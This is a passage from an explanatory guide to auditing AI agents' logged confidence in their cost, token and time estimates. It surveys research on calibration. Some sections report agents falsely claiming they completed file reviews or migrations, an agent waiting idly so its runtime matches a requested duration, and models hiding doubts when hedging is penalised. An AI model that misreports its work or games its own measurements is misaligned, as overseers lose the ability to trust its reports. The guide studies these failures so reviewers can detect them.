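If the first call reads L = 5,000 tokens and each later call reads g = 1,000 more than the one before, ten calls read 95,000 tokens in total and twenty read 290,000. An agent that expects ten calls but needs twenty has therefore predicted half of the calls but only about a third of the input tokens. Real conversations grow less evenly, but a few extra repair attempts can still make the token estimate further off than the call estimate.

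An agent's cost in dollars depends on the type of tokens it uses as well as the number. When Bai and colleagues ran their study, GPT-5 cost $1.25 per million input tokens, $0.125 per million cached input tokens (text the provider had already processed), and $10 per million output tokens. A million tokens could therefore cost anything from 12.5 cents to $10. An entry that estimates an agent's running costs should state the unit and, if the unit is dollars, the prices assumed.

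### Estimates repeated during the run

An agent that has finished half of a task has more evidence about the remaining half. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether agents' estimates improve with that evidence. They recorded runs with no budget limit, then replayed each record up to a given turn and asked the same model how much more the task would require. The model could answer with an interval or say the task couldn't be finished within a stated budget. Because the questions came after the original run, answering them didn't add to the usage being estimated.

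The test covered GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B in four environments, with roughly 2,000 to 3,000 estimates for most combinations of model and environment. The table shows how often the intervals contained the actual remaining amount in successful runs.

| Environment | Remaining budget | Worst model | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle | Tokens | 8.8% | 46.4% |
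| Search-R1, questions that require web-style searches | Tokens | 0% | 36.5% |
| SWE-bench, repairs to software | Tokens | 6.5% | 44.3% |
| Warehouse, a simulated electronics supplier | Dollars, weeks and storage space | 17.3% | 50.2% |

Actual amounts that fell outside the estimated interval were usually above it. Underestimates outnumbered overestimates in all 20 combinations of model and environment, and at every stage of the runs. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, and the two Claude models were the least.

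Models that completed more tasks were not reliably better at estimating. Across the 20 combinations, task success and estimate quality correlated at only about 0.35. On Search-R1, for example, Opus solved more tasks than Sonnet (75.8% against 71.1%), but its intervals contained the actual amount less often (23.1% against 36.5%). A company that chooses an agent for its results should check its estimates separately.

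On runs that eventually failed, the agents were also slow to report that the task was infeasible. After spending 60% of the budget, they still described it as feasible more than 70% of the time. That share dropped sharply only in the last fifth of the run, when little of the budget was left.

Their warnings were still useful when they came. Lin and colleagues calculated that stopping each run at the first "impossible" would have saved 28% of the tokens that Opus spent on failed runs and 64% of those that GPT-5.2 spent. It would also have lowered success rates by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points across the five models, because some of the stopped runs would have succeeded. The savings came mainly from Warehouse and SWE-bench, and were close to zero on Search-R1, where most runs were short. Opus gave no warning on 107 of its 169 failed runs, so a manager shouldn't treat the absence of a warning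 as evidence that a project is on track.

Training improved predictions of whether a run would succeed much more than estimates of how much it would use. After a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, was trained on Sokoban records, its accuracy at predicting success rose from 25.5% to about 90%. The share of its intervals that contained the actual amount rose from 10.5% to 47%, and that required a second stage of training with rewards. In three tests, models trained on one environment kept only 17–36% of their score in another, which suggests that practice at estimating tokens may do little to improve estimates of contractors' bills.

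### A predictor trained on finished runs

The records of a run may contain more information about its final token use than the agent uses. In *TokenCast*, Ouyang, Yue and colleagues (2026) trained a statistical program on finished runs to forecast token use without asking a language model. They collected 11,712 runs of 240 tasks by six agent models. They compared the program's forecasts with the agents' own estimates and with a rule that always predicts the median from past tasks.

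The table gives the mean absolute error on SWE-bench Verified, in thousands of tokens. The rows marked "during the run" cover only the tokens still to come, which in itself makes their errors smaller, so comparisons are meaningful within a row.

| Agent model and moment | Median of past tasks | Agent's own estimate | TokenCast |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before the run | 179 | 152 | 144 |
| GPT-5.4, during the run | 130 | 126 | 80 |
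| Claude Opus 4.6, before the run | 171 | 139 | 151 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, during the run | 133 | 122 | 89 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, before the run | 193 | 164 | 158 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, during the run | 151 | 132 | 70 |

Before the run, the errors in the agents' estimates were 15–19% smaller than the median rule's, and TokenCast had no consistent advantage over the agents. During the run, the agents' errors were only 3–12% smaller than the median rule's, although the agents could see everything that had happened so far. TokenCast's errors were 33–54% smaller, so the run did provide informative evidence, but the agents made little use of it.

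The same pattern held more widely. Ouyang and colleagues compared TokenCast with the best of four alternatives for each combination of model and task set. On average, TokenCast's error was 2.2% larger before the run but 27.8% smaller once calls had finished.

TokenCast separates a stretch of work into the number of calls, the growth of the conversation, and the remaining cost. This lets it account for how text added early makes every later call more expensive. After each call, its most important inputs included the number of tokens the last call had read, the number of items left on the agent's to-do list, and the number of calls that had passed without progress. In one coding run, its forecast of the total rose when a test failed and fell again after a workaround passed.

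A program of this kind needs relevant past data. When Ouyang and colleagues applied it to a new kind of task, its errors during the run were 47% larger than those of the agents' own estimates without further training, and 15% smaller after training on 20 tasks from the new area. Twenty migrations would probably be less informative than twenty coding tasks, because each migration's token record includes many separately measured calls and migration projects differ more from one another. Until a company has such records, the agent's own estimate may be better than the program's.

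### Forecasts of running time

Agents' time estimates have erred in the opposite direction. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three recent agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks, ranging from exam questions to software engineering and research. They then timed the agents on each task in a separate session with no time limit.

| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Fable 5.1 |
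|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts that were too long | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| Median forecast | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Median running time | 6 minutes | 10 minutes | 13 minutes |
| Average ratio of forecast to running time | about 3 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| Typical factor by which forecasts missed | 3.8 | 2.9 | 2.6 |

The last two rows measure different things. If an agent forecasts 30 minutes for a 10-minute task and 10 minutes for a 30-minute task, both forecasts miss by a factor of 3. But the ratios of forecast to actual time are 3 and 1/3, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is 1, so the agent has no average bias. Astra and Fable were close to this, with large errors that partly cancelled out. Sol's forecasts were consistently too long. Dividing them by 3 would remove the average bias. The same correction would make Astra's and Fable's forecasts much too short.

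Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also checked whether the agents gave much the same forecast for every task. They fitted the equation

log(forecast) = α + β × log(running time)

β is 1 if forecasts grow in proportion to running time and 0 if they don't change with it. It was 0.89 for Sol and Fable and 1.12 for Astra. With a β of 0.89, the forecast for a task that takes ten times as long is about 7.8 times as long. The agents therefore had a reasonable sense of which tasks were longer, unlike the models in the token study, whose forecasts barely rose for the tasks that used the most tokens.

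Working for a set time is a different skill from forecasting. When the instructions requested a particular duration, Astra's running time was typically off by a factor of 1.18, compared with 2.9 for its forecasts. But in 14 of 158 runs with usable transcripts, Astra appeared to finish the work and then issued a command to wait.

This creates a problem for a conviction log. An agent that can see its own forecast of 30 minutes might make the forecast come true by waiting or checking its work until the time is up. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko avoided this by keeping the forecasts separate from the runs. A reviewer who can't keep them separate should at least look at what the agent did towards the end of the run.

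An agent's memory is also a poor source for how long a task took, a problem that a timer outside the agent's control avoids. For 23 finished tasks, the researchers asked each agent how long it had taken. When Sol had its original session available, its answers were typically off by a factor of only 1.07. After the researchers removed timestamps and other clues about time, Sol's answers were off by a factor of 5.38 and the other two agents' by about 2.6. Most of Sol's and Astra's error came from short exam questions.

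### Possible reasons for the opposite errors

Perhaps the time forecasts are long because models learn about durations mostly from text about human work. If developers write that a repair took an afternoon, a model might forecast a similar time for its own work, even though it writes code much faster. This is conjecture, and *AgentTime* doesn't test it directly.

A preliminary experiment in the same paper provides some evidence that the models don't just repeat human durations as their own. Claude Fable 5 estimated that a skilled professional would need about four times as long as it would, and Sol gave a ratio of about three. The models might still start from human durations and shorten them too little. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also suggest that models may learn typical durations from timestamps in their training data, or that their forecasts may depend on assumptions about how fast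 they generate text. They note that their experiments can't distinguish between these explanations.

The agents' errors also differ from the planning fallacy, the well-known human tendency to underestimate how long one's own tasks will take. If models had simply copied this tendency, their time forecasts should have been too short.

Agents have much less human experience to copy when they estimate tokens, because people don't measure their work that way. They could underestimate tokens as the conversation grows, because an agent that considers only the useful steps will leave out the tokens used to reread the conversation at each one. Rereading cached text adds many tokens but probably little time, so the same agent could underestimate its tokens and overestimate its minutes on a single task. This is also conjecture, because none of these studies asked the same agents for both estimates.

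The difference might also come from the models or the tasks. The agents that overestimated their running time are newer than the agents that underestimated their token use in the two other studies, and they had more varied tasks. Separating these explanations would require asking the same agents to estimate both time and tokens in one experiment.

Reviewers shouldn't assume that an agent's estimates are too high or too low until they have measured the error separately for each quantity, and they should measure again when the agent changes. A reviewer who had read only the token studies might double every estimate, which would make Sol's time forecasts about six times too long on average. Forecasts of success need a separate check, because an agent can be too confident that its work will succeed and still overestimate how long it will take.

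### Intervals that promise a confidence level

An agent whose estimates are too low is biased, but it isn't necessarily overconfident, because it might also say that its estimates are very uncertain. To test for overconfidence, researchers need to know how sure the agent claims to be, and most of these studies didn't collect this in a form that can be scored.

| Study | Quantity | What the agent stated | Confidence level |
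|---|---|---|---|
| Bai and colleagues | Tokens | Single amounts and a confidence | Not tied to a definite claim |
| Ofengenden and Andriushchenko | Minutes | A single amount | None |
| Lin and colleagues, BAGEN | Remaining tokens, dollars, weeks and storage | An interval, or "impossible" | None |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Tokens | 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | 90% |
| Epstein and colleagues | General quantities, such as pennies needed to cover a state | An interval | Several levels up to 99% |

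The BAGEN prompts for token estimates asked for an interval that was as tight as possible while still covering the actual amount, but they didn't specify how often it should do so. A hit rate of 47% is therefore not a broken promise in the way that 47% coverage from 90% intervals would be. The scoring rule doesn't imply a fixed level either. For an interval that contains the actual amount R, the score is

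score = 1 − (width of interval)/R

with a minimum of 0, and an interval that misses scores 0. Suppose an agent correctly believes that the remaining use is equally likely to be anywhere between 500 and 1,500 tokens. Its best interval under this rule runs from about 960 to 1,500 and contains the actual amount only 54% of the time. An agent could thus understand its uncertainty perfectly and still miss nearly half the time. In this example, however, all of the misses would be overestimates, so the rule doesn't explain why the agents' intervals were usually too low.

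Epstein and colleagues did specify the confidence level, in a benchmark called FermiEval. The share of small models' intervals that contained the true value stayed at about 65% as the confidence level rose, even at 99%. Epstein and colleagues attribute this to a "perception tunnel", in which a model behaves as if it were sampling from only part of the distribution it has inferred and ignoring the tails, where unlikely values lie.

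A simple calculation shows how this could produce such flat results. Suppose a model's full distribution is right, but it considers only the middle 65% of it. An interval that contains a share q of what the model considers will then have

actual coverage = 0.65 × q

This gives 59% coverage at the 90% level, 62% at 95% and 64% at 99%, close to GPT-4o-mini's 63%, 59% and 64%. The theory shows why requesting 99% instead of 90% might not help, because the model would widen its interval towards the edge of a range that was already too narrow. The match doesn't prove the theory, since a model with a badly placed central estimate could also miss often.

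Epstein and colleagues also tried to correct the intervals. Conformal prediction, which widens intervals according to the size of past misses, brought coverage to 99% and reduced the interval score by 54%. They also tested a method that uses the model's token probabilities and another that adjusts its stated quantiles. Conformal prediction suits a conviction log best because it needs only past intervals and their actual outcomes.

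The models in *TokenCast* were mostly newer, but their intervals were still too narrow. On 48 tasks that agents ran repeatedly, the range between the models' stated 5th and 95th percentiles should have contained 90% of the results, but it contained fewer.

| | Before the run | After each call |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage of the agent's 90% intervals | 52.7% | 77.0% |
| Coverage of TokenCast's 90% intervals | 82.0% | 91.2% |
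| Average width, agent | 354,300 tokens | 232,000 tokens |
| Average width, TokenCast | 752,500 tokens | 379,100 tokens |
| Interval score, agent | 3,334,600 | 941,600 |
| Interval score, TokenCast | 1,547,900 | 574,300 |

Before the run, TokenCast's intervals were more than twice as wide as the agents', but their interval score was less than half as large (lower is better), so the reduction in the number and size of misses outweighed the extra width. The comparison favours TokenCast in one respect, because Ouyang and colleagues used separate tasks to adjust its intervals but not the agents'. Even with that adjustment, the coverage of TokenCast's intervals before the run was below 90%.

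The coverage of the agents' intervals improved once work had begun, but their central estimates improved little relative to the median rule. A manager who asks for a new interval after the test export may get a more reliable range but no better central estimate. These results are for tokens only and exclude the newest agents, which gave single amounts without intervals in *AgentTime*.

### Dollars, weeks and a simple check on bias

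BAGEN's Warehouse environment is the closest of these tests to a business budget. The agent manages an electronics supplier with $500,000 in cash, ordering goods from factories and supplying five retailers. The demand figures come from 22 weeks of a real distributor's sales. At each two-week turn, the model estimates how much more spending, time and storage space it will need to reach a cash target.

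Lin and colleagues compared the midpoints of the agents' intervals with a straight-line projection:

remaining cost = (cost so far / turns so far) × total turns − cost so far

The agents usually estimated storage space more accurately than this formula, especially early on, but the formula was often about as accurate for spending. A reviewer can make the same comparison for the migration. If contractors have billed $18,000 after two of six weeks, the formula projects another $36,000, for a total of $54,000. The projection would be misleading if most of the work came at the start, but an agent whose revised estimates are no better than the formula's over many projects adds little useful information.

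Warehouse leaves out much of what makes a migration hard to price, because the agent in the simulation decides what to buy and the rules fix the prices. In a migration, contractors can find faulty records, the customer can change the scope, and the final invoice can include unplanned work. The tendency to underestimate spending in Warehouse is a reason to watch for overruns, but it doesn't show how much to add to a $40,000 estimate.

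A company can check whether its agent's estimates tend to be too high or too low by counting how many projects overrun. If the agent's central estimates are unbiased, in the sense that each project is equally likely to cost more or less than estimated, nine or more of ten independent projects would overrun only about 1% of the time. That result would therefore be strong evidence that the estimates are too low. Seven or more would overrun about 17% of the time, so a reviewer who sees seven overruns should wait for more results before drawing a conclusion.

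Estimates that were too low need to be counted separately for cost, duration and token use. If an agent underestimated cost on nine of ten projects and overestimated duration on nine of ten, a combined count would show that ten of the twenty estimates were too low, and the agent would appear to have no bias.

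## When the logged confidence is not what the agent acts on

Conviction logging assumes that the agent has some doubt about its estimate, reports that doubt when asked, and uses the same doubt when it decides what to do. If the agent reports 0.9 confidence that the migration will cost at most $48,000, the manager expects it to plan as though an overrun were unlikely but possible. The assumption can fail because the agent acts on something other than the number it reports, because the setting discourages it from mentioning doubt, or because it has no doubt to mention.

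### Bets, searches and challenges

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, measured the confidence of seven models and then gave them decisions in which that confidence should have mattered. In one test, the models gave probabilities for 366 Metaculus questions about future events. They then received $100 and market odds for each question, with an instruction to bet in line with their beliefs. One version asked them to maximise their expected money, and another the expected logarithm of their money, which rewards caution. Under the logarithmic goal, a model that gives an event probability p, when the market implies a lower probability m, should bet this share of its money on the event:

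share = (p − m)/(1 − m)

A model that believes 0.7 when the market implies 0.45 should therefore bet about 45% of its money that the event will happen. Six of the seven models always bet on the right side when the event was a fair coin toss, so most could handle such a task. On the real questions, each model bet on the side its own probability favoured at most 79% of the time, and some, including the GPT models, often bet against that side. Under the logarithmic goal, not betting at all would have brought most models closer to the bet their beliefs implied.

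Unstable estimates are a more plausible explanation for the bets on the opposite side than the influence of the market odds. The betting prompt told the models to form their own estimate first, and this new estimate may have differed from the earlier one. In that case a model would have acted on its estimate at the time, but the earlier estimate, if logged, would still have been a poor guide to its bet. The market odds could also have changed the models' estimates, but a model that moves part of the way from 0.7 towards the market's 0.45 still has an estimate above 0.45, so it should bet less, but on the same side.

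In another test, the models answered 400 trivia questions and gave their confidence. They then saw the same questions with a search tool, which the prompt described as reliably correct, and were told to use it only if they were unsure. Most models searched somewhat more often when their confidence had been lower, but Mistral Small's stated confidence had almost no relation to whether it searched. Models often answered without searching even when their confidence was near zero. An agent planning the migration might similarly give a 40% chance that the database holds at most 2 million records, and then finish the budget without running the query that would count them.

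Pal and colleagues also told models that their answers were wrong and recorded whether they changed them. A consistent model keeps its high-confidence answers more often than its low-confidence ones. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 1 is perfect consistency, GPT-4o scored 0.84 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.44. On graduate-level science questions, Gemini scored −0.17, meaning it was slightly more likely to change its higher-confidence answers. The test measured confidence from token probabilities or repeated answers, so its results are less relevant to a log of stated confidence.

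Better-calibrated models were barely more consistent, with an average correlation of 0.17 across the tests. Seven models are too few to measure this precisely, but the result suggests that a low ECE in the log does not show that the agent's decisions depend on the logged numbers.

In Pal and colleagues' challenge test, confidence measured by repeated answers had an average consistency of 0.61, compared with 0.41 for token probabilities from the same three open models. Stated confidence averaged 0.36, but they used it only in the other two tests, where they didn't use repeated answers, so the averages don't show which of these two measures is better.

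Asking for a number may also change what an agent does. When the prompt told the three open models to end their answers with a percentage, the match between their reactions to challenges and their confidence as measured from repeated answers improved by 0.19 on the same scale. The match with confidence measured from token probabilities improved by only 0.01. A conviction log might therefore make an agent slightly more consistent, but this is weak evidence from small models that are now well out of date.

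### Probabilities and diagnoses

*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gaps in newer models. The study tested GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek R1 and Llama-4 Scout on four medical tasks, with 200 cases per task and five repetitions. The model gave the probability that a patient had a condition in one conversation, then diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or deferred in a separate one.

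The researchers' main test looks for information that affected a model's decisions but not its stated probabilities. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% chance of heart disease, but diagnoses it in 40 of them. If those 40 turn out to have heart disease more often than the other 60, the model's decisions reflected information that its stated probability didn't. The researchers can run this test without knowing how the model weighs a missed illness against a false alarm.

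All 16 combinations of model and task failed this test. To measure the gap, Yamin and colleagues predicted the true condition from the stated probability alone, and then from the probability and the decision together. The table shows how much adding the decision reduced the predictions' squared error.

| Model | Average over four tasks | Heart disease only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
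| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

The average gap was small for the stronger models, and the averages for DeepSeek and for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning were not clearly different from zero. On heart disease, though, even these models' stated probabilities left out a fair amount of the information they had. Recalibrating the probabilities did not make them pass the test, so a company that corrects its agent's numbers against past outcomes may still be missing information that the agent acts on.

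The decisions usually moved in the same direction as the probabilities. This relationship was clear in nine of the 16 combinations and weak in six. Only Llama-4 Scout, on children's fevers, clearly violated it. Yamin and colleagues also told the models that they would be scored by squared error, a proper scoring rule. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek, this changed the probabilities about as much as asking again did.

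The models did worse when Yamin and colleagues checked whether their probabilities agreed with one another. In the migration, for example, the chance of staying within budget has to satisfy

P(within budget) = P(within budget if the database is small) × P(small) + P(within budget if it is large) × P(large)

If the agent gives a 70% chance that the database is small, a 95% chance of staying within budget if it is, and a 40% chance if it isn't, its overall chance of staying within budget should be 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 ≈ 0.79. A logged confidence of 0.9 would contradict those answers. On similar checks, the models typically had much larger errors than a simple statistical program trained on the medical data. Models whose decisions fitted their probabilities well didn't necessarily do better on these checks.

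A model could pass all of these tests without holding the beliefs it reports. Yamin and colleagues say a pass is closer to not disproving the report than to proving it, and that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its beliefs without being detected.

The two studies differ in their models, tasks and measures, so the smaller gaps in the medical study can't be attributed to progress alone. Stated confidence was also related to decisions in Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment and in Kumaran's test of whether models would commit to their answers. The strength of this relationship varies between models and tasks, so a company should measure it for its own agent.

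### Captures in a game with a hidden piece

An agent can also be most overconfident at the moment it acts. Joshi (2026), in *Confident at the moment of action*, had models play a variant of chess in which a player wins by capturing one particular enemy piece, and each side can secretly change which of its pieces that is. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for the location of the opponent's key piece. In 80 games, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it had given at least a 50% chance of being the key piece, and only one of them was.

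The setting is very narrow, and the other models did better. GPT-5 mini was right in 2 of 14 such captures, Gemini 3 Flash in 7 of 24, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 4 of 8. Gemini 3 Flash was right in 4 of 10 when it could write longer responses. These samples are too small to rank the models reliably. Joshi cites a separate benchmark on which Flash-Lite was the worst calibrated of 15 models.

Captures are a biased sample too, because a piece that is easy to capture is less likely to be the one the opponent is protecting. Once the rules no longer determined the answer, no method Joshi tried did reliably better than giving every piece the same probability. This explains why the model seldom found the key piece, but not why it was so confident, since it could have given every piece a low probability.

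The game provides less evidence about whether the model acted on its beliefs. In 91 captures where the model had listed at least two candidates, the captured piece was on its list only 24 times, about as often as chance would predict. But chess players capture pieces for many reasons, so these moves weren't necessarily mistakes. In one game, the model won by capturing a piece that it had given no chance of being the key piece. A migration can likewise stay within budget for a reason the agent never considered, such as a contractor's discount, so a good outcome on one project doesn't show that the agent's confidence was justified.

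Long tasks may also leave gaps in a log. In the first 25 turns, 86% of Flash-Lite's replies contained a valid move and usable probabilities, but only 48% did in the next 25. In ordinary chess with the same reply format, the share fell less, to 66%.

### Settings that discourage doubt

An agent may leave its doubts out of a reply because the prompt discourages caveats. In a small informal experiment in 2026, four models each went through eight scenarios twice. Every scenario contained a problem worth mentioning, such as a false premise or an unanswerable question, and the models could write in a private notebook for the researchers as well as reply to the user. GPT-4o mentioned the problem only in the notebook in 5 of its 16 cases and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in 2, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4 never did.

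In another condition, the prompt described a user who preferred short answers and would penalise hedging. Gemini mentioned the problem in 2 of 16 cases, compared with 13 without the penalty. The count fell from 14 to 10 for GPT-4o, from 16 to 14 for Claude, and from 14 to 12 for Grok. On a different set of 32 cases, the penalty reduced Gemini's count from 27 to 10 but had no effect on GPT-4o's. Telling the models who would read the answer made little difference.

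This is weak evidence. Two runs of the same scenario aren't independent, so the effective sample is smaller than 16. Claude and GPT-4o classified the replies and were also among the models tested. A notebook addressed to researchers might also prompt a model to produce reservations that played no part in its answer. The experiment tested whether models mentioned problems in words, so it doesn't show that a penalty for hedging would raise a logged probability.

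Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found stronger evidence that the setting affects the reported confidence itself. They presented the same answers either as the model's own or as the user's. For one group of wrong answers, the models reported almost no confidence when the answers were presented as the user's, but up to 60% when they were presented as their own. The models could recognise these answers as doubtful, but their reported confidence didn't always reflect it.

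Companies often tell customer-facing agents to be brief and sound confident. If the planning agent works under such an instruction, the confidence question should go in a separate prompt without it, and the log should record the full instructions as part of the prompt version. A reviewer can also ask for the agent's confidence in 20 or 30 estimates, both with and without the instruction. If the agent consistently reports higher confidence with the instruction, the instruction accounts for part of that confidence.

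### Errors that leave no doubt to report

A better prompt can't bring out doubt that an agent doesn't have. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten small open models to predict their chances of answering multiple-choice questions correctly. Before training, the models' stated confidence barely correlated with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation averaged 0.73 on topics left out of the training data, but this time the researchers read confidence from the models' internal activity instead of asking for a number.

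They wanted to know what the models had learned, so they compared the trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right answer. Consistency measured how strongly it favoured any one answer, right or wrong:

consistency = 1 − H/log(M)

Here M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's answers, which is zero if it always chooses the same option and log(M) if it chooses all of them equally often. Suppose a model has four options and chooses a wrong one 97% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. Its accuracy is 0.01, but its consistency is about 0.88. If its confidence follows consistency, that confidence will be high even though its answers are almost always wrong.

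Confidence tracked accuracy more closely than consistency only when the test questions were close to the training data. When Yax and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on arithmetic and tested it on similar arithmetic, its confidence had a correlation of 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. When they trained it on medical questions and tested it on other medical specialties, the correlations were 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Confidence also tracked consistency more closely when models trained on arithmetic answered questions about science or medicine.

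Confidence that follows consistency can still be useful, because a competent model's consistent answers are usually correct, but it fails on errors that the model makes every time. On the medical questions, Qwen's confidence in such errors was often high. Its predicted accuracy never fell below the 25% expected from guessing, although its actual accuracy did on many questions. Yax and colleagues conclude that a model may be unable to detect these errors on its own, because a false belief can be as strong in the model as a true one.

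The models were small, answered without reasoning, and chose from fixed options, so the finding may not apply to a leading agent that can research a budget. If it does, an agent that always leaves out the cost of correcting faulty records, as the ten runs that shared the same quotes did, will have no doubt about that cost. Logging its confidence would then not expose the omission. Past invoices might help, since the models learned how accurate they were only on the kinds of questions where they had seen their own results.

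Stated confidence can still catch some errors that repeated answers miss. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked two model families 100 trivia questions. Stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94, compared with 0.77 and 0.79 for agreement with three extra answers. All three extra answers matched the original wrong answer in four of one model's nine errors and two of the other's eight. These results rest on only 17 errors, and trivia may be much easier to judge than a budget.

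On some tasks, a model's confidence hardly varies between right and wrong answers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six models tried to identify which text a teenager had written. DeepSeek V4's confidence averaged 88 out of 100 and typically varied by only about 5 points. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and GPT-4o were more confident on average when they were wrong. Confidence was a better predictor of which model had answered than of whether the answer was right. The task is unusual, but the same problem would be easy to spot in a log, because nearly all of an agent's entries would have similar numbers.

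### Why the agent's final report can't settle an entry

If an agent can't detect its own errors, its final report won't reveal them. Agents also claim to have done work that their own records show they didn't do. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent has to review a collection of files. They counted a file as touched if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else, and compared the agent's report with the record of its tool calls.

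In 67.9% of 1,140 review runs by 12 models, the agent left at least one file untouched. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the untouched files. The table shows the results of 100 runs for each of five models.

| Model | All files touched | Gap admitted | Gap not mentioned | Falsely claimed complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
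| Claude Opus 5 | 39 | 25 | 0 | 36 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47 | 13 | 1 | 39 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41 | 3 | 22 | 34 |
| Grok 4.6 | 18 | 20 | 54 | 8 |
| GLM-5.3 | 40 | 21 | 8 | 31 |

These false claims hid defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that had touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete. In a separate experiment, requiring agents to delegate work to other agents increased the number of complete reviews, but most of the incomplete ones were still misleading.

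Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to be demanding, so the rates don't apply to agents' work in general. They developed the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison between models. They also used a language model to classify the reports, but recording which files the agents had touched required no such judgement.

A conviction log could make an overconfident agent look well calibrated if it took outcomes from the agent's own reports. In these results, agents falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and touched every file in 366. If an agent had logged a confidence of 0.7 before each run and also reported all 366 complete reviews as complete, 68% of the reviews would count as complete based on its final reports, and it would look almost perfectly calibrated. The tool calls show that only 32% were complete, so the agent would actually be overconfident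 by 38 percentage points.

Passing tests don't always show whether a logged estimate was right either. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a database migration in which new, rebuilt and recovered tables all needed the same indexes, which speed up searches. Two tests of the indexes passed, and the agent reported "All tasks complete". But if a table's key already combined several columns, the code stopped before making sure the indexes existed. A log entry for such a migration should specify that someone other than the agent will check every table.

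### Comparing confidence with the agent's behaviour

A reviewer can look for doubts that the logged confidence leaves out by comparing it with what the agent recommends. Suppose an agent logs 0.9 confidence that the migration will cost no more than $48,000, and a contractor offers to cap the cost at that amount for a $3,000 fee. If overruns average $10,000, the cap saves money on average only when the chance of an overrun is above 30%. An agent that logs a 10% chance of an overrun but recommends the cap is either less sure than it reports or assumes that the company would pay extra to avoid risk. The reviewer should ask which before deciding whether to trust the 0.9.

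With enough entries, she can apply Yamin and colleagues' idea. Suppose the agent gave 40 budgets a 0.9 chance of holding and recommended extra protection for 10 of them. Four of those 10 overran, as did two of the other 30. If the recommendations added no information about which budgets would overrun, a difference at least this large in that direction would occur about 3% of the time. The agent's recommendations would then be a better guide than its stated confidence to which of these budgets to check.

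The record of tool calls can show whether the agent tried to resolve its doubts. For claims that the agent could have checked easily, such as the number of records in the database, the reviewer compares how often it ran the check at low and high confidence. She needs the confidence logged before the check, since a successful query should raise it. If the agent checks equally often at 0.4 and 0.9, it isn't using its confidence to decide what to check, and a rule that requires a check below some confidence level would be safer than leaving the decision to the agent.

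Repeated estimates can also be compared with the stated confidence. Seven of the ten cost estimates in set A above were at most $48,000, although the agent had stated a 0.9 chance of staying within that limit. If each estimate had a 90% chance of being that low, seven or fewer would be within the limit about 7% of the time, so the difference is worth asking about but doesn't prove that the agent was overconfident. Small differences in the stated confidence matter even less. When Meyer and colleagues asked about the same answers again using different words with the same meaning, the confidence changed by an average of 0.04 to 0.08, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed a threshold of 0.8. A reviewer should therefore ask again before acting on a confidence close to a threshold.

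## Running a calibration review, with a worked log

A calibration review compares the confidence an agent stated over some period with what happened. The reviewer works in this order:

1. Collect the settled entries that came due during the period.
2. Count the unsettled entries from the same period and note why each has no outcome.
3. Group the entries by type of claim.
4. Compute the scores for each group.
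5. Read the entries behind the worst misses.
6. Write the finding, including what the log can't show.

Suppose the company that migrated its customer records has used the same agent to plan many other projects. For each one, the agent logged its confidence that the cost would stay within a stated ceiling. In the first half of 2027, the claims for 46 projects came due. Forty of these claims have outcomes. The other six don't, because the company cancelled four of the projects and has incomplete ledgers for two. The agent had stated 0.9 confidence in all six.

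### Choosing the entries

The reviewer should select entries by due date, because a claim that a project will stay under a cost ceiling can fail early but can't be confirmed until the project ends. Suppose ten other projects are half finished on the day of the review, and two have already passed their ceilings. If she counts those two as failures and leaves out the eight that are still open, she adds two failures and no successes, even though some of the eight may finish under their ceilings.

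Software that filters by the date of the prediction can cause the same problem. Bernstein, the coding-agent program with a calibration log, can limit a report to one kind of decision and to a recent period, such as the last seven days. That probably suits Bernstein's decisions, which settle quickly, but few budgets settle within a week. Bernstein also skips damaged lines in its log and mentions them only in a debugging message, so it helps to compare the number of lines in the file with the number of entries in the report.

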